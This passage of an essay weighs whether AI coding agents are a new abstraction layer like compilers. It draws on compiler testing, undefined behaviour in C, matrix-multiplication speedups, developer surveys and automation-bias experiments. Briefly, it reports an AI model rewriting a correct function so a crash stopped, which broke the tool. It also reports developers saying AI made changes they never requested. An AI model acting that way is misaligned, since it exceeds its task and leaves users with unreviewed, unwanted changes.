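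Such errors were still rare in good releases. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random Csmith programs with a series of GCC and LLVM releases. GCC 4.5.0 produced wrong code in 0.0054% of tests and LLVM 2.8 in 0.0002%, although LLVM 2.4 had reached 7.5%. These rates don't apply to ordinary software. Csmith is designed to generate unusual code, which should make errors more common, but the developers had already fixed many bugs that Csmith found, which should make them rarer. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a failure. By then LLVM may have had no bugs left that Csmith's style of program could trigger.

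Other people's testing protects a programmer best when her code resembles theirs. Yang and colleagues warn that people who write operating systems, use obscure compiler settings or generate code automatically can run into compiler bugs quite often. They quote a statement on the website of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, that most problems with compiling it came from compilers. GMP's maintainers probably needed a working knowledge of the layer beneath.

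CompCert, a C compiler developed by Leroy and his colleagues, instead relies on a machine-checked proof for its reliability. The proof covers 14 translation steps and shows that the compiler's output preserves the behavior of any source program free of undefined behavior. It does not guarantee that CompCert will accept a given program. Leroy notes that a useless compiler that rejected every program would also meet this standard of correctness.

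CompCert's proof rules out miscompilation only in the parts of the compiler it covers, although *Context and motivations* describes the result as ruling out all risk of miscompilation. In the version Leroy describes, the proof left out the part that reads and simplifies C and the part that turns assembly into the final file. Csmith found six bugs of one kind in the unproved front end, including one that made CompCert return 0 for a comparison whose correct answer was 1. The developers responded to these bugs by extending the proof. Yang and colleagues also found that CompCert's description of the processor did not limit the size of a certain number.

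After that, Csmith found no more wrong code in the version under development, despite about six years of processor time. The optimization bugs it found in every other compiler it tested were absent from the start. This is impressive evidence for the proof, and the failures were where one would expect them, outside the proof or in its assumptions.

### Code with no defined meaning

A C programmer can still get unexpected results from a perfect compiler, because the guarantee covers only safe programs. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of *undefined behavior*, which are things a program might do for which the standard requires no particular result. Adding 1 to the largest possible signed integer is one of them.

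Consider a function that returns 1 if x + 1 is greater than x, and 0 otherwise:

```
int bigger(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

Mathematically the answer is always 1, but on a typical processor it should sometimes be 0, because a 32-bit signed integer can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. If the processor adds 1 to that, the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648, which is not greater.

But a compiler can treat overflow as if it never happens. Then x + 1 is always greater than x, and the whole function shrinks to two instructions, one that puts 1 in the result register and one that returns. Yang and colleagues found that versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler treated the comparison as always true. The same compilers gave −2,147,483,648 for the largest integer plus 1. So a program could print a large negative number for x + 1 and still report that it was greater than x.

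This matters when someone writes the comparison as a safety check. A programmer who wants a counter to stop before it overflows might let the program continue only if x + 1 > x. The compiler can remove that check, and no test with ordinary values of x will reveal this. Yang and colleagues report a similar case from Google's Native Client, software for confining untrusted programs. After a routine cleanup, the code shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is also undefined, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

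Here a programmer needs to know the C standard's rule on signed overflow. Knowing how a processor adds doesn't help, and makes her more likely to trust the check, because it would work on the processor. If she declares x as unsigned, the standard requires the result to wrap around to 0, and the compiler has to keep the comparison. CompCert avoids this problem by defining the result of signed overflow.

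### The same answer, much later

A language definition usually doesn't specify speed, so two equally correct programs can take very different times to run. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that as transistors reach their smallest practical size, better software, algorithms and hardware design are the most promising ways to make computers faster. A favorite example of Leiserson's is multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns each.

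To compute each entry of the answer, the program multiplies the 4,096 numbers in a row of the first matrix, A, by the matching numbers in a column of the second, B, and adds up the products. The full answer takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. Lecture slides from MIT give the following times on a machine with 18 processor cores. Most rows of the table build on the one before, and the last uses a ready-made library from Intel.

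| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 9 |
| C | 1,155.77 | 18 |
| C with the loops reordered | 177.68 | 118 |
| Compiler optimizations switched on | 54.63 | 385 |
| Work shared among the cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Work split into blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 30,272 |
| Programmer chooses vector instructions | 0.39 | 53,292 |
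| Intel's library | 0.41 | 51,497 |

Python starts so far behind largely because an interpreter reads and carries out each statement as the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program beforehand. The next step, which cuts the running time from 1,155.77 seconds to 177.68, only reorders three nested loops and produces the same answers.

*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) explains why the order matters. The computer stores a matrix row by row, and the processor fetches numbers from memory in blocks of neighbors, which it keeps for a while in a small, fast store called a cache. The original loops moved down the columns of B, where each number is 4,096 places from the previous one, so the program needed only one number from each block at that moment. The reordered loops moved along the rows and used the whole block. The program took 3,056.63 seconds with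 the worst of the six possible orders, about 17 times as long as with the best. One of the leaks in Spolsky's essay is nearly the same example, a program that goes through a large table across or down.

Splitting the work into blocks makes even better use of the cache. To compute one full row of the answer, which has 4,096 entries, the program reads all of B and accesses memory about 16.8 million times. A 64-by-64 square also has 4,096 entries, but computing it requires only 64 rows of A and 64 columns of B, or about 528,000 accesses.

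Sharing work among the cores can make a program much slower. Leiserson's program took 3.18 seconds when it ran the outermost loop in parallel, but 531.71 seconds when it did the same with the innermost loop, nearly ten times as long as the version that used a single core.

### Who should learn the machine

Spolsky would say that every programmer should learn about caches and registers, because abstractions leak without warning. When a correct program takes hours to run, a programmer who doesn't know about caches has no reason to suspect the order of her loops.

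Leiserson adds that not understanding the layer beneath used to matter less. Between 1977 and 2004, the clock speed of similarly priced Apple computers rose from 1 MHz to 1.8 GHz, so a programmer with a slow program could wait for a faster machine. After 2004, clock speeds leveled off and manufacturers added more cores instead. Extra cores generally speed up a program only if someone adapts it to use them.

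Intel's library takes 0.41 seconds, against 0.39 for the best hand-tuned version, and a user can call it without knowing what a cache is. Python users can also rely on libraries for speed. In PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a call to NumPy, a numerical library, ran about 3,000 times faster than loops in plain Python, though PyPy warns that the problem suits Python so badly that it exaggerates such differences. Most programs also have little to gain from such speedups. Users are unlikely to notice when a task that takes a hundredth of a second becomes ten times faster, and Leiserson himself quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning that premature optimization is the root of all evil.

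I think the case for specialists is the stronger one if "learning the machine" means learning to write assembly.

In every version in the table down to 0.70 seconds, the programmer doesn't have to name any processor instructions. Choosing the vector instructions by hand, the step closest to assembly, makes the program only 1.8 times faster. The people who write Intel's library have to take that step, but a few people can do it for everyone else.

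The case for wider learning is stronger if programmers need only a rough picture of how the machine is put together. To fix the loops, a programmer has to know that the computer stores rows one after another and fetches neighboring values together. This is a *device model* in Kieras and Bovair's sense, about as shallow as the diagram of the phaser bank, and it links her goal to something she can change. It is useful to anyone who writes long-running calculations in C, but much less useful to someone who calls a library from Python. These measurements show how much time could be saved, but not how often the knowledge leads people to save it, because none of them compares programmers who have such a model with programmers who don't.

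Backus came to think programmers still had to know too much. He complained that Fortran and its successors "keep our noses pressed in the dirt of address computation", and wanted languages that would let people describe the result as a whole. He thought such languages would catch on only when they could be run at a cost not much higher than that of existing ones, the same test he had set for Fortran in 1954.

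## Whether AI-written code is another layer of the same kind

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs on request, now let people do in English something like what Backus wanted. Some programmers conclude that agents are the next compilers and that people will soon stop reading Python too.

In 2023, when the tools were much weaker, Haldar argued in *LLMs are compilers* that AI-written code is another layer of abstraction, like a compiler. Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, had solved half of a set of introductory programming exercises from their text alone, and about 80% once people reworded the text. When the code was wrong, developers tended to reword the request or write the code themselves rather than debug it. Haldar predicted that such tools would eventually be as reliable as compilers.

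Dash adds that a team working only from specifications and tests would have to pay for enough spare attempts that one failure does little harm. He thinks elegant Python may become like hand-tuned assembly, something people ask for only in special cases. In *Agentic Coding*, Rizvi-Martel (2026) compares today's resistance to agents with the mistrust people had of earlier layers when they were new.

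Siddhartha Rai agrees that AI raises the level at which programmers work, but in *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, on BLOG@CACM, he also lists what someone would have to tell an AI before it could write a useful sorting program: what the records are, which part of each record to sort by, where the data comes from and how to format the result. This information is often scattered across documents or exists only in the heads of the people who designed the system. A C compiler doesn't need any of it, because the programmer has already put it into the source code.

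### A request with two right answers

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "list customers by last purchase". Ben last bought something in June and Ana in March. Chloe opened an account but has never bought anything. The agent writes a query in SQL, a language for databases:

```
SELECT c.name, MAX(p.day) AS last_purchase
FROM customers c JOIN purchases p ON p.customer_id = c.id
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
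ORDER BY last_purchase DESC;
```

JOIN pairs each customer with their purchases. Chloe has none, so she is left out and the list reads Ben, Ana. If the agent writes LEFT JOIN instead, the database keeps customers without purchases and leaves their date blank, so Chloe is on the list too.

Both programs do what the owner asked. The first suits her if she wants to thank recent buyers. But if she wants to find inactive accounts, it leaves some of them out, and with thirty thousand customers she probably won't notice.

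Even the second query doesn't specify whether blank dates go first or last, and databases differ on this. A programmer can look up the rule in the database's manual, but there is no manual for "list customers by last purchase". George Hotz, writing as geohot (2025), argues in *ai coding* that different versions of a compiler may produce different output but are all meant to follow the language's specification, and that English has no such specification.

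Keles's main argument against the compiler analogy, in a blog post from early 2026, is that many different programs can satisfy the same request. Even a model that never made things up and always produced a reasonable program, he argues, would have to choose how to store the data, how to handle unusual cases and errors, and how secure to make the program. The user may not find out which choices the model made until much later.

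A similar gap explains an apparent mistake in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits. The company asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python, and all three answered n + 1. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined behavior, but in Python it just gives a larger number. Trail of Bits faults the models for missing this difference.

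By Leroy's standard for compilers, however, the translation is correct, because it gives the right answer wherever the C program has one. It would be wrong only if the C programmer was relying on how a particular compiler handles overflow, and nobody could tell that from the function. Yang and colleagues could find bugs by comparing compilers because each of their test programs had only one correct result. Three models that produce the same translation, or that all leave out Chloe, may just have made the same guess.

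The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to programming in ordinary language long before language models existed. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that people wrongly see formal symbols as a burden. He considered them a privilege because a few simple rules for using them exclude all sorts of nonsense. He thought native languages feel natural because they make it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also doubted that giving the machine more of the work would leave less for the person, since a new way of communicating can add work for both.

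Dijkstra suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. People have now built them, and almost anyone can get a program from one. His worry about using them has held up better. The shop owner's request makes sense and sounds complete, so she has no reason to think about what is missing.

### Randomness is a smaller problem

According to Haldar, the most common objection to the analogy is that compilers are deterministic and language models are not. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, raised it in 2025 in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*. He recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but says he can't store his prompts and count on the same behavior each time.

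C programmers could stop looking at assembly partly because compilation was repeatable, so the objection is reasonable. But saving the code solves most of the problem. Suppose an agent writes JOIN 70% of the time and LEFT JOIN 30%. Once the owner saves one of the two queries, that query handles Chloe's record the same way every time it runs.

Now suppose a different model has no randomness and always writes JOIN. If the owner wanted Chloe on the list, she gets the wrong list every time. She might be better off with the random model, because if two attempts produced different lists, she would notice a question she had forgotten to answer.

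Users can also reduce the randomness by lowering a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, points out that this helps only while the prompt and the model stay the same. Programmers change the prompt whenever they want a better result, and companies update their models. So randomness remains a nuisance for a team that wants to throw its code away and regenerate it from the prompt.

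Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that engineers have always built reliable systems out of unreliable parts. For example, programmers can't predict exactly when a running program will clear out unused memory, or in what order its parallel threads will run. They can tolerate this variation because a correct program gives an acceptable answer whenever the cleanup happens. But variation in AI-written code can change the answer itself, such as whether Chloe is on the list. Haldar recommends detailed specifications, tests and human feedback, which help mainly by supplying what the request left out.

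### Which version people keep

A month later, the owner notices that Chloe is missing. A C programmer fixing a mistake like this would correct the source, recompile it and discard the old machine code. The owner instead types "include people who haven't bought anything", and the agent edits its earlier query. Her first request is now out of date, and neither of her messages describes the whole program. Only the query contains all the decisions, including some she never thought about, such as putting the newest purchases first.

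Das (2025) compares this to saving a compiler's output and making all later changes there. Pan (2026), in *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive*, says the generated code is the asset and prompts are more like chat messages than source code.

The owner could delete the query, merge her two messages and generate a new query from them. That is harmless for four lines of SQL but risky for a large program, because the new version might differ on every point the instructions left open, after staff and other software had come to depend on how the old version handled them. Loukides advises programmers to stop regenerating code and work on it directly once they need to reproduce and fix bugs.

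Someone who never reads generated code is worse off than a C programmer who never reads assembly, because the C programmer can still work out what the program will do by reading the C. Loukides borrows the phrase "repository of determinism" for the layer that people consult to find this out. For most AI-written software, that layer is still a language like Python or SQL.

She also benefits from other people's bug reports. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) describes production compilers as products of a software community as well as code. But only one shop uses this customer list, so nobody else will discover that Chloe is missing and report it. AI companies can correct a common failing in their next model, but that doesn't fix the programs earlier models wrote.

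Under Dash's proposal, the specification is what people would keep. This works well when someone can say precisely what the program should do. According to Fowler's *Fragments* of May 14 (2026), one group used language models to build a program in the language Rust that behaves like GNU's compiler for COBOL, an old business language. It came to 70,000 lines and took three days. The group could run the existing compiler to find out what the new one should do for any input, and Fowler remarks on the value of good regression tests, which check that a program still behaves as it did before.

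Most new software has no finished original to copy. In *Conversation*, Joshi and Fowler (2025) discuss Joshi's view that a first specification is at best a hypothesis, because programmers make many small design decisions only as they work through the code. Keles expects specifying and checking to become the core skills of programming.

A specification can still be much shorter than the program. "Put customers with no purchases at the end" is enough to deal with Chloe, though thinking of her case is harder than writing the instruction.

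### Delegating to an agent and to a person

The shop owner could have given the same vague request to a human programmer, who might also have forgotten Chloe, and she wouldn't have read his code either. Keles concedes that people have always written vague requirements. If agents are more like hired programmers than like compilers, they only have to do as well as a person would with the same request, rather than meet a compiler's standard.

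By that measure, agents have improved very quickly. In Willison's (2025) description, an agent writes code, runs and tests it, and edits it if there are errors. In Osmani's *The Factory Model*, agents repeat this for hours and increasingly for days, while people define the outcome and review the result. In 2023 Haldar was impressed that Copilot could solve four-fifths of a set of beginners' exercises. Three years later, language models could reproduce a compiler in three days. Haldar's forecast looks much more plausible than when he made it, and ordinary coding mistakes are becoming a weaker reason for people to read the code.

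An agent's own tests help less with questions that the user never answered. If the agent assumes that the owner wants only buyers, it may test the query on a set of buyers, and the query will pass. Tests from someone who knows the program's purpose can catch more. Trail of Bits describes a case in which the AI model Claude stopped a plagiarism detector from crashing by rewriting a function that had been correct. The detector then no longer found anything, and the project's own tests failed. Two files whose names differed only in capitalization had caused the crash.

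A good programmer would also ask the owner about customers who have never bought anything. Agents can ask such questions, but often don't. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 software professionals in Bangladesh. Eleven said that AI sometimes acted on its own assumptions when requirements were unclear. One had watched it build subscription tiers without asking what each should include. All 20 said it had made changes they hadn't requested. Jahan and colleagues also cite work by Mu and others in which models wrote more correct code for ambiguous requirements if they asked questions first, so this weakness looks fixable.

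Even if agents asked all the right questions, a program that an agent wrote and nobody read would still differ from one written by a hired programmer, because no person would have understood it. An agent can explain the code later, and 25 of the 118 people who told Jahan and colleagues how AI had improved their software mentioned help with understanding code. But unless someone has recorded the reasons for a decision, the agent has to guess at them from the code, as a new employee would.

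### How many developers still read the code

Recent surveys suggest that most developers still check generated code, but not all of it. Of the 137 people who answered the survey by Jahan and colleagues in June 2026, 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-generated code, and 78.1% said they reviewed it manually. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, and 56% said they inspected the line-by-line record of changes. Sonar, which sells code-checking software and so has an interest in the subject, surveyed over 1,100 developers from October 2025. Only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it to a project, though 96% did not fully trust it.

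These figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone who checks most of the time would count as verifying regularly in the first survey, but not as always checking in Sonar's. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) also said they checked code that would go to customers more strictly than internal or experimental work.

It is less clear how much generated code there is to read. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that 7,258 surveyed web developers attributed an average of about 56% of their code to AI, up from about 28% a year earlier. Sonar puts the share at 42%. *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (LeadDev, 2026) reports that most teams use AI for a quarter of their code or less.

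Many developers say there is already too much to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. One of the interviewees in Bangladesh had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't reached every file. LeadDev reports that 57% of organizations require a person to review all AI-generated code, but people may not follow such a rule. A respondent to Jahan and colleagues admitted submitting generated code without review because of a deadline.

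Developers may also understand their own programs less well. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees in Bangladesh had difficulty recovering the reasons behind AI-generated code, and seven blamed missing comments or documentation. Another respondent wrote that after AI added functions nobody had requested, "we lost the implementation knowledge". These people volunteered for the study, and human programmers also write puzzling code, so the interviews can't show how much of the difficulty is due to AI.

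Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. They did not measure whether this is happening. All the survey figures here are self-reports, and none measures how often the code was wrong or how well anyone understood it. Developers can misjudge even how fast they work. Choudhuri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

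Some newcomers protect themselves by limiting what they delegate. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result, rather than by the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One junior engineer said she used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether the answer was right. Many experienced developers are instead using AI to extend what they can do. Choudhuri and colleagues asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI now let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% of the answers described work that had previously been beyond them or impractical.

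## What knowledge it takes to notice a wrong answer

A junior engineer told Bastos and Ribeiro that she used AI only for things she already knew how to do. She was assuming that someone who can do a job will notice when a tool has done it badly. Psychologists can test this by planting wrong answers in a tool's output and counting how many people catch them. Their results suggest she was partly right. People who know more catch more errors, but they also miss many in work they could have done themselves.

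### A calculator with planted errors

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) had university students solve problems with an on-screen calculator. They told the students they were helping to test a tutoring program. In the first study, half of the 240 students had a normal calculator. The other half had one that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems and rounded to a whole number, so it gave 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12.

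The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if she typed in the whole calculation at least twice, or if she entered the right answer after seeing the wrong one. Retyping produced the same wrong answer. At the end, students could also write comments about the study, and so could report a problem with the calculator.

Students with the normal calculator almost never retyped these two problems, so retyping is a fair sign of doubt. Among students with the faulty calculator, 20 of 94 who used it for the subtraction problem showed suspicion, as did 8 of 109 who used it for the division problem. Only 4 of the 120 students mentioned any suspicion at the end.

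LaCour and colleagues thought the errors might have been too subtle. They pilot-tested larger ones and found that only adding 120% to the answer made much difference, so they used that error in a second study with 120 new students. They also included two errors that break a basic rule of arithmetic. The calculator gave a negative answer for −9 × −7 and added 3 to the answer for 0.5 × 0.9.

| Calculation | Calculator showed | Correct answer | How a user could tell | Users who showed suspicion |
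|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 60 | 52 | 4 − 2 is 2, so the answer ends in 2 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 648 | 563.83 | 12 × 600 is already 7,200 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1994 − 1942 | 114 | 52 | Years in the same century are less than 100 apart | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | about 1,240 | 563.83 | Even dividing by 10 gives only 677 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | −63 | 63 | Two negatives multiply to a positive | 42 of 72 (58%) |
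| 0.5 × 0.9 | 3.45 | 0.45 | Half of 0.9 is less than 0.9 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

LaCour and colleagues had expected errors that break a rule to be more noticeable than errors of size, but found that they weren't. The difficulty of the problem seemed to matter more than the type of error. Almost three-quarters of the students who used the calculator for 0.5 × 0.9 showed no suspicion when it gave 3.45.

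The students reasonably trusted the calculator, since real ones hardly ever get a division wrong. But people do press the wrong keys, which produces the same kind of wrong number. A student who doesn't question 1,240 here would probably not question it after her own typing mistake either.

### Where an expectation comes from

To reject an answer, a user needs some idea of what it should be, and that idea must come from outside the tool. It can be as rough as the answer's size, sign or last digit, and how rough it is determines which errors the user can catch.

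A student using a calculator to find 6,766 ÷ 12 may know only that dividing by 12 makes a number smaller, so the answer must be below 6,766. The wrong answers 648 and 1,240 both pass that test. If she divides by 10 instead, by moving the decimal point, she gets about 677. Dividing by 12 must give less than that, which rules out 1,240 but not 648. To catch 648, she needs a closer estimate, such as 12 × 600 = 7,200. That is more than 6,766, so the answer must be below 600. A wrong answer of 573.83 would still pass all of these checks, and to catch it she would have to multiply back or do the division again.

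The last digit is a better check for the subtraction, but the student has to work out that it should be 2. LaCour and colleagues remark that 60 should have looked strange because it ends in 0 "rather than an even number", but 0 is even, so checking only whether the answer should be odd or even would not rule out 60.

Jackson is therefore only partly right that estimating and computing are separate abilities. The student can do without long division, but she needs to know what 12 times 6 is. Estimation replaces a hard calculation with an easy one, so someone who finds the easy one difficult has no quick way to check the answer.

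Few people seem to make such estimates deliberately. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it and tended not to evaluate it afterwards. They suspect that people mostly notice wrong answers automatically, when something about an answer is strange enough to catch their attention. In the first study, they made the calculator wait four seconds before showing some students the answer, hoping they would use the time to estimate, but the delay made no detectable difference.

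Wording the problem in everyday terms helped only when the errors were large. Some students saw "1,994 minus 1,942", while others had to say how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994. In the first study the wording had no reliable effect, which isn't surprising, since the wrong answer was 60, a plausible age for a grandmother. In the second study the answer was 114, which is strange only as an age, and students with the concrete wording were much more likely to be suspicious. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, they found that the bigger error had done little to make students who saw only numbers more suspicious.

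The students also took a 28-question test of general ability with numbers, covering risk, fractions, graphs, probability and estimation. Those with higher scores were more likely to show suspicion in all three studies. Each extra point raised the odds by about 22% in the first study and 13% in the second. The more numerate students caught more errors while using the calculator just as often as the others.

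In the third study, students who did well could win a $5 gift card. They scored higher on the number test than the earlier groups but were no more suspicious of the calculator than the students in the second study. The prize was small, but trying harder seems to help people with the questions in front of them more than it makes them doubt the calculator.

These studies don't settle whether learning arithmetic by hand gives people a feel for numbers, as Dave Thomas says it does. LaCour and colleagues measured numeracy but didn't teach it, and their test mixed understanding with calculation. More numerate students might also differ in other ways, such as being more careful.

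An expectation can also be wrong. In the second study, LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25², this time without tampering with the calculator. By convention, the minus sign applies after squaring, so the answer is −27.5625. Only 7 of the 120 students got it right. Most sensibly began by typing 5.25 × 5.25, but then left the answer positive because they thought two minus signs would cancel. If the calculator had shown these students the correct answer, they would have had reason to doubt it.

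Nursing students make a related kind of mistake when they work out drug doses. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review by Stake-Nilsson, Almstedt and colleagues (2022), describes three studies of calculators in dosage exams. In one study of 166 students, those with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Another found that calculators didn't help with conceptual problems, though they may have raised scores slightly. The third found no significant difference.

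Suppose a doctor orders 250 mg of a drug that comes in 500 mg tablets. A nurse who divides 500 by 250 on a calculator gets two tablets instead of half of one, four times the right dose. The division is correct, so redoing it on paper would give 2 again. She will catch the mistake only if she sees that the order is for less than one tablet.

### Radiologists and false AI findings

Specialists should have better expectations than students do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with three levels of experience. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or missing what it fails to flag, instead of looking for the evidence oneself. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammogram findings, and saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions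 were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups of radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the software's suggestions were right, but by almost 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that compared its radiologists only on cases the software got right would learn almost nothing about which of them would notice its errors.

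The very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The suggestions may not have caused all of those errors. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how often they would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions correctly on their own. But the direction of the errors is evidence that the suggestions contributed. When the supposed AI rated a mammogram too high, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

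*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But such frequent errors also give users many more chances to become suspicious than a better system would.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read the scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. Ten of the scans had a false mark.

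Without the software, the three least experienced readers said there was certainly no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments about places the software wrongly marked. With the software, they said so in only 7. For the three board-certified radiologists in the middle group, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. For the three neuroradiologists, who specialize in the brain, it was 19 both with and without the software.

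The software's ten false marks help explain this. Five were on loops in a blood vessel, three on small widenings where an artery branches off, and two on tiny side branches, all of which can look like an aneurysm. Someone who has seen hundreds of these structures can recognize them, but a beginner who sees a mark on something roundish has no explanation for it except the software's.

The beginners also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the specialists found 94% without it. Telling beginners to ignore the marks would have made them miss more aneurysms.

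Kim and colleagues had three readers in each group, so they can't show that specialists are immune, and Dratsch and colleagues' figures suggest they aren't. The tasks may also differ in difficulty. A false mark gives the reader a particular place to inspect, while a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole examination, and a suggestion may more easily sway someone who is hesitating between two ratings. Kim and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, because it missed none in their cases. Many of their readers said they weren't very worried about misses, since they assumed the makers had designed the software to find everything.

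People who notice an error don't always reject it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding by the software for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

### Errors in lessons and in code

Learners are in a worse position than inexperienced radiologists, because they are asking about things they don't yet know. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual mistakes. The 177 participants could consult an online textbook and search the web. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants got a small bonus for reporting them. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. On the practice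 problems, those who saw the errors got 25–30% right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants saw no need to check an answer that didn't conflict with what they already knew. An expert could follow that rule fairly safely, but a beginner who knows nothing about a topic will never find a conflict, so she will never see a reason to check. Participants with less prior knowledge also lost more accuracy on the practice problems when the chatbot made errors. Li therefore suggests introducing chatbots later in a course, once students have the basics.

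Some errors are easier for a beginner to catch because the answer contradicts itself. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners detected more logical errors when the chatbot gave shorter answers. A reader needs to pay attention to see that a conclusion doesn't follow from the sentence before it, but may not need to know much statistics. Shorter answers didn't lead the learners to consult other sources, though, and a wrong fact in a well-argued answer would still look fine.

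Programmers have trouble spotting errors in AI-written code even when they know the language. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true whenever the program reaches it. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases.

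A reader who agrees with the general idea of an assertion can approve it without trying it on an example, and so miss that it is wrong. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, an assertion might require the result to be greater than every number in the list. This is wrong because the largest number is itself in the list, and it isn't greater than itself. Explanations didn't reliably fix this problem in Kaufman's experiment, and poor ones could make the programmers both less accurate and more confident.

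Professional experience may help little if it doesn't cover the kind of error in question. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote code that had to use security functions correctly, sometimes with Copilot and sometimes without. They knew the researchers would assess security. Copilot helped them write code that worked, but nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it, whatever their background, and many didn't realize theirs was insecure. A program with a security hole can give the right output every time the developer runs it, so to notice the hole, she has to know what an attacker might try.

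None of these programming studies gave beginners and experts the same planted errors, as the mammogram experiment did. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier research in which both novices and experts had difficulty detecting errors in AI-written code. That fits the results for professionals, but it does not show how much better the experts are.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs on a much larger scale, in code that an AI model wrote for 917 students in a first programming course. The model got so many of the exercises right that the students had little reason to read its code, so they had another AI step add a small bug to programs that would have passed. In one example, the inner loop of a sorting program started at the beginning of the list instead of just after the current item. In a standard sort of this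 type, that change puts 3, 1, 2 into the order 3, 2, 1 instead of 1, 2, 3. Someone reading the code has to spot one wrong starting value, but anyone who runs it on three numbers can see that the result is backwards.

The students, however, didn't have to notice the errors on their own, because Pădurean and colleagues had warned them that the code was likely to contain mistakes and the website showed them which tests had failed. When a planted bug rather than their own prompt had caused the failure, students edited the code directly more often and were more likely to succeed on their next attempt. So beginners can often repair a small error once they know it is there. Outside a classroom they may get no such warning, and people check a tool's output less carefully when it is nearly always right.

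### Two answers to one determinant

In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013), the mathematicians Durán, Pérez and Varona describe catching an error that nobody had planted. They were trying to extend Karlin and Szegő's 1961 theorem that certain determinants are always positive. They conjectured that the same was true of a wider class, and were using Mathematica, a computer algebra system, to search for a negative determinant that would disprove it. They had set up the problem using only integers, which ruled out rounding errors, and they trusted the results completely.

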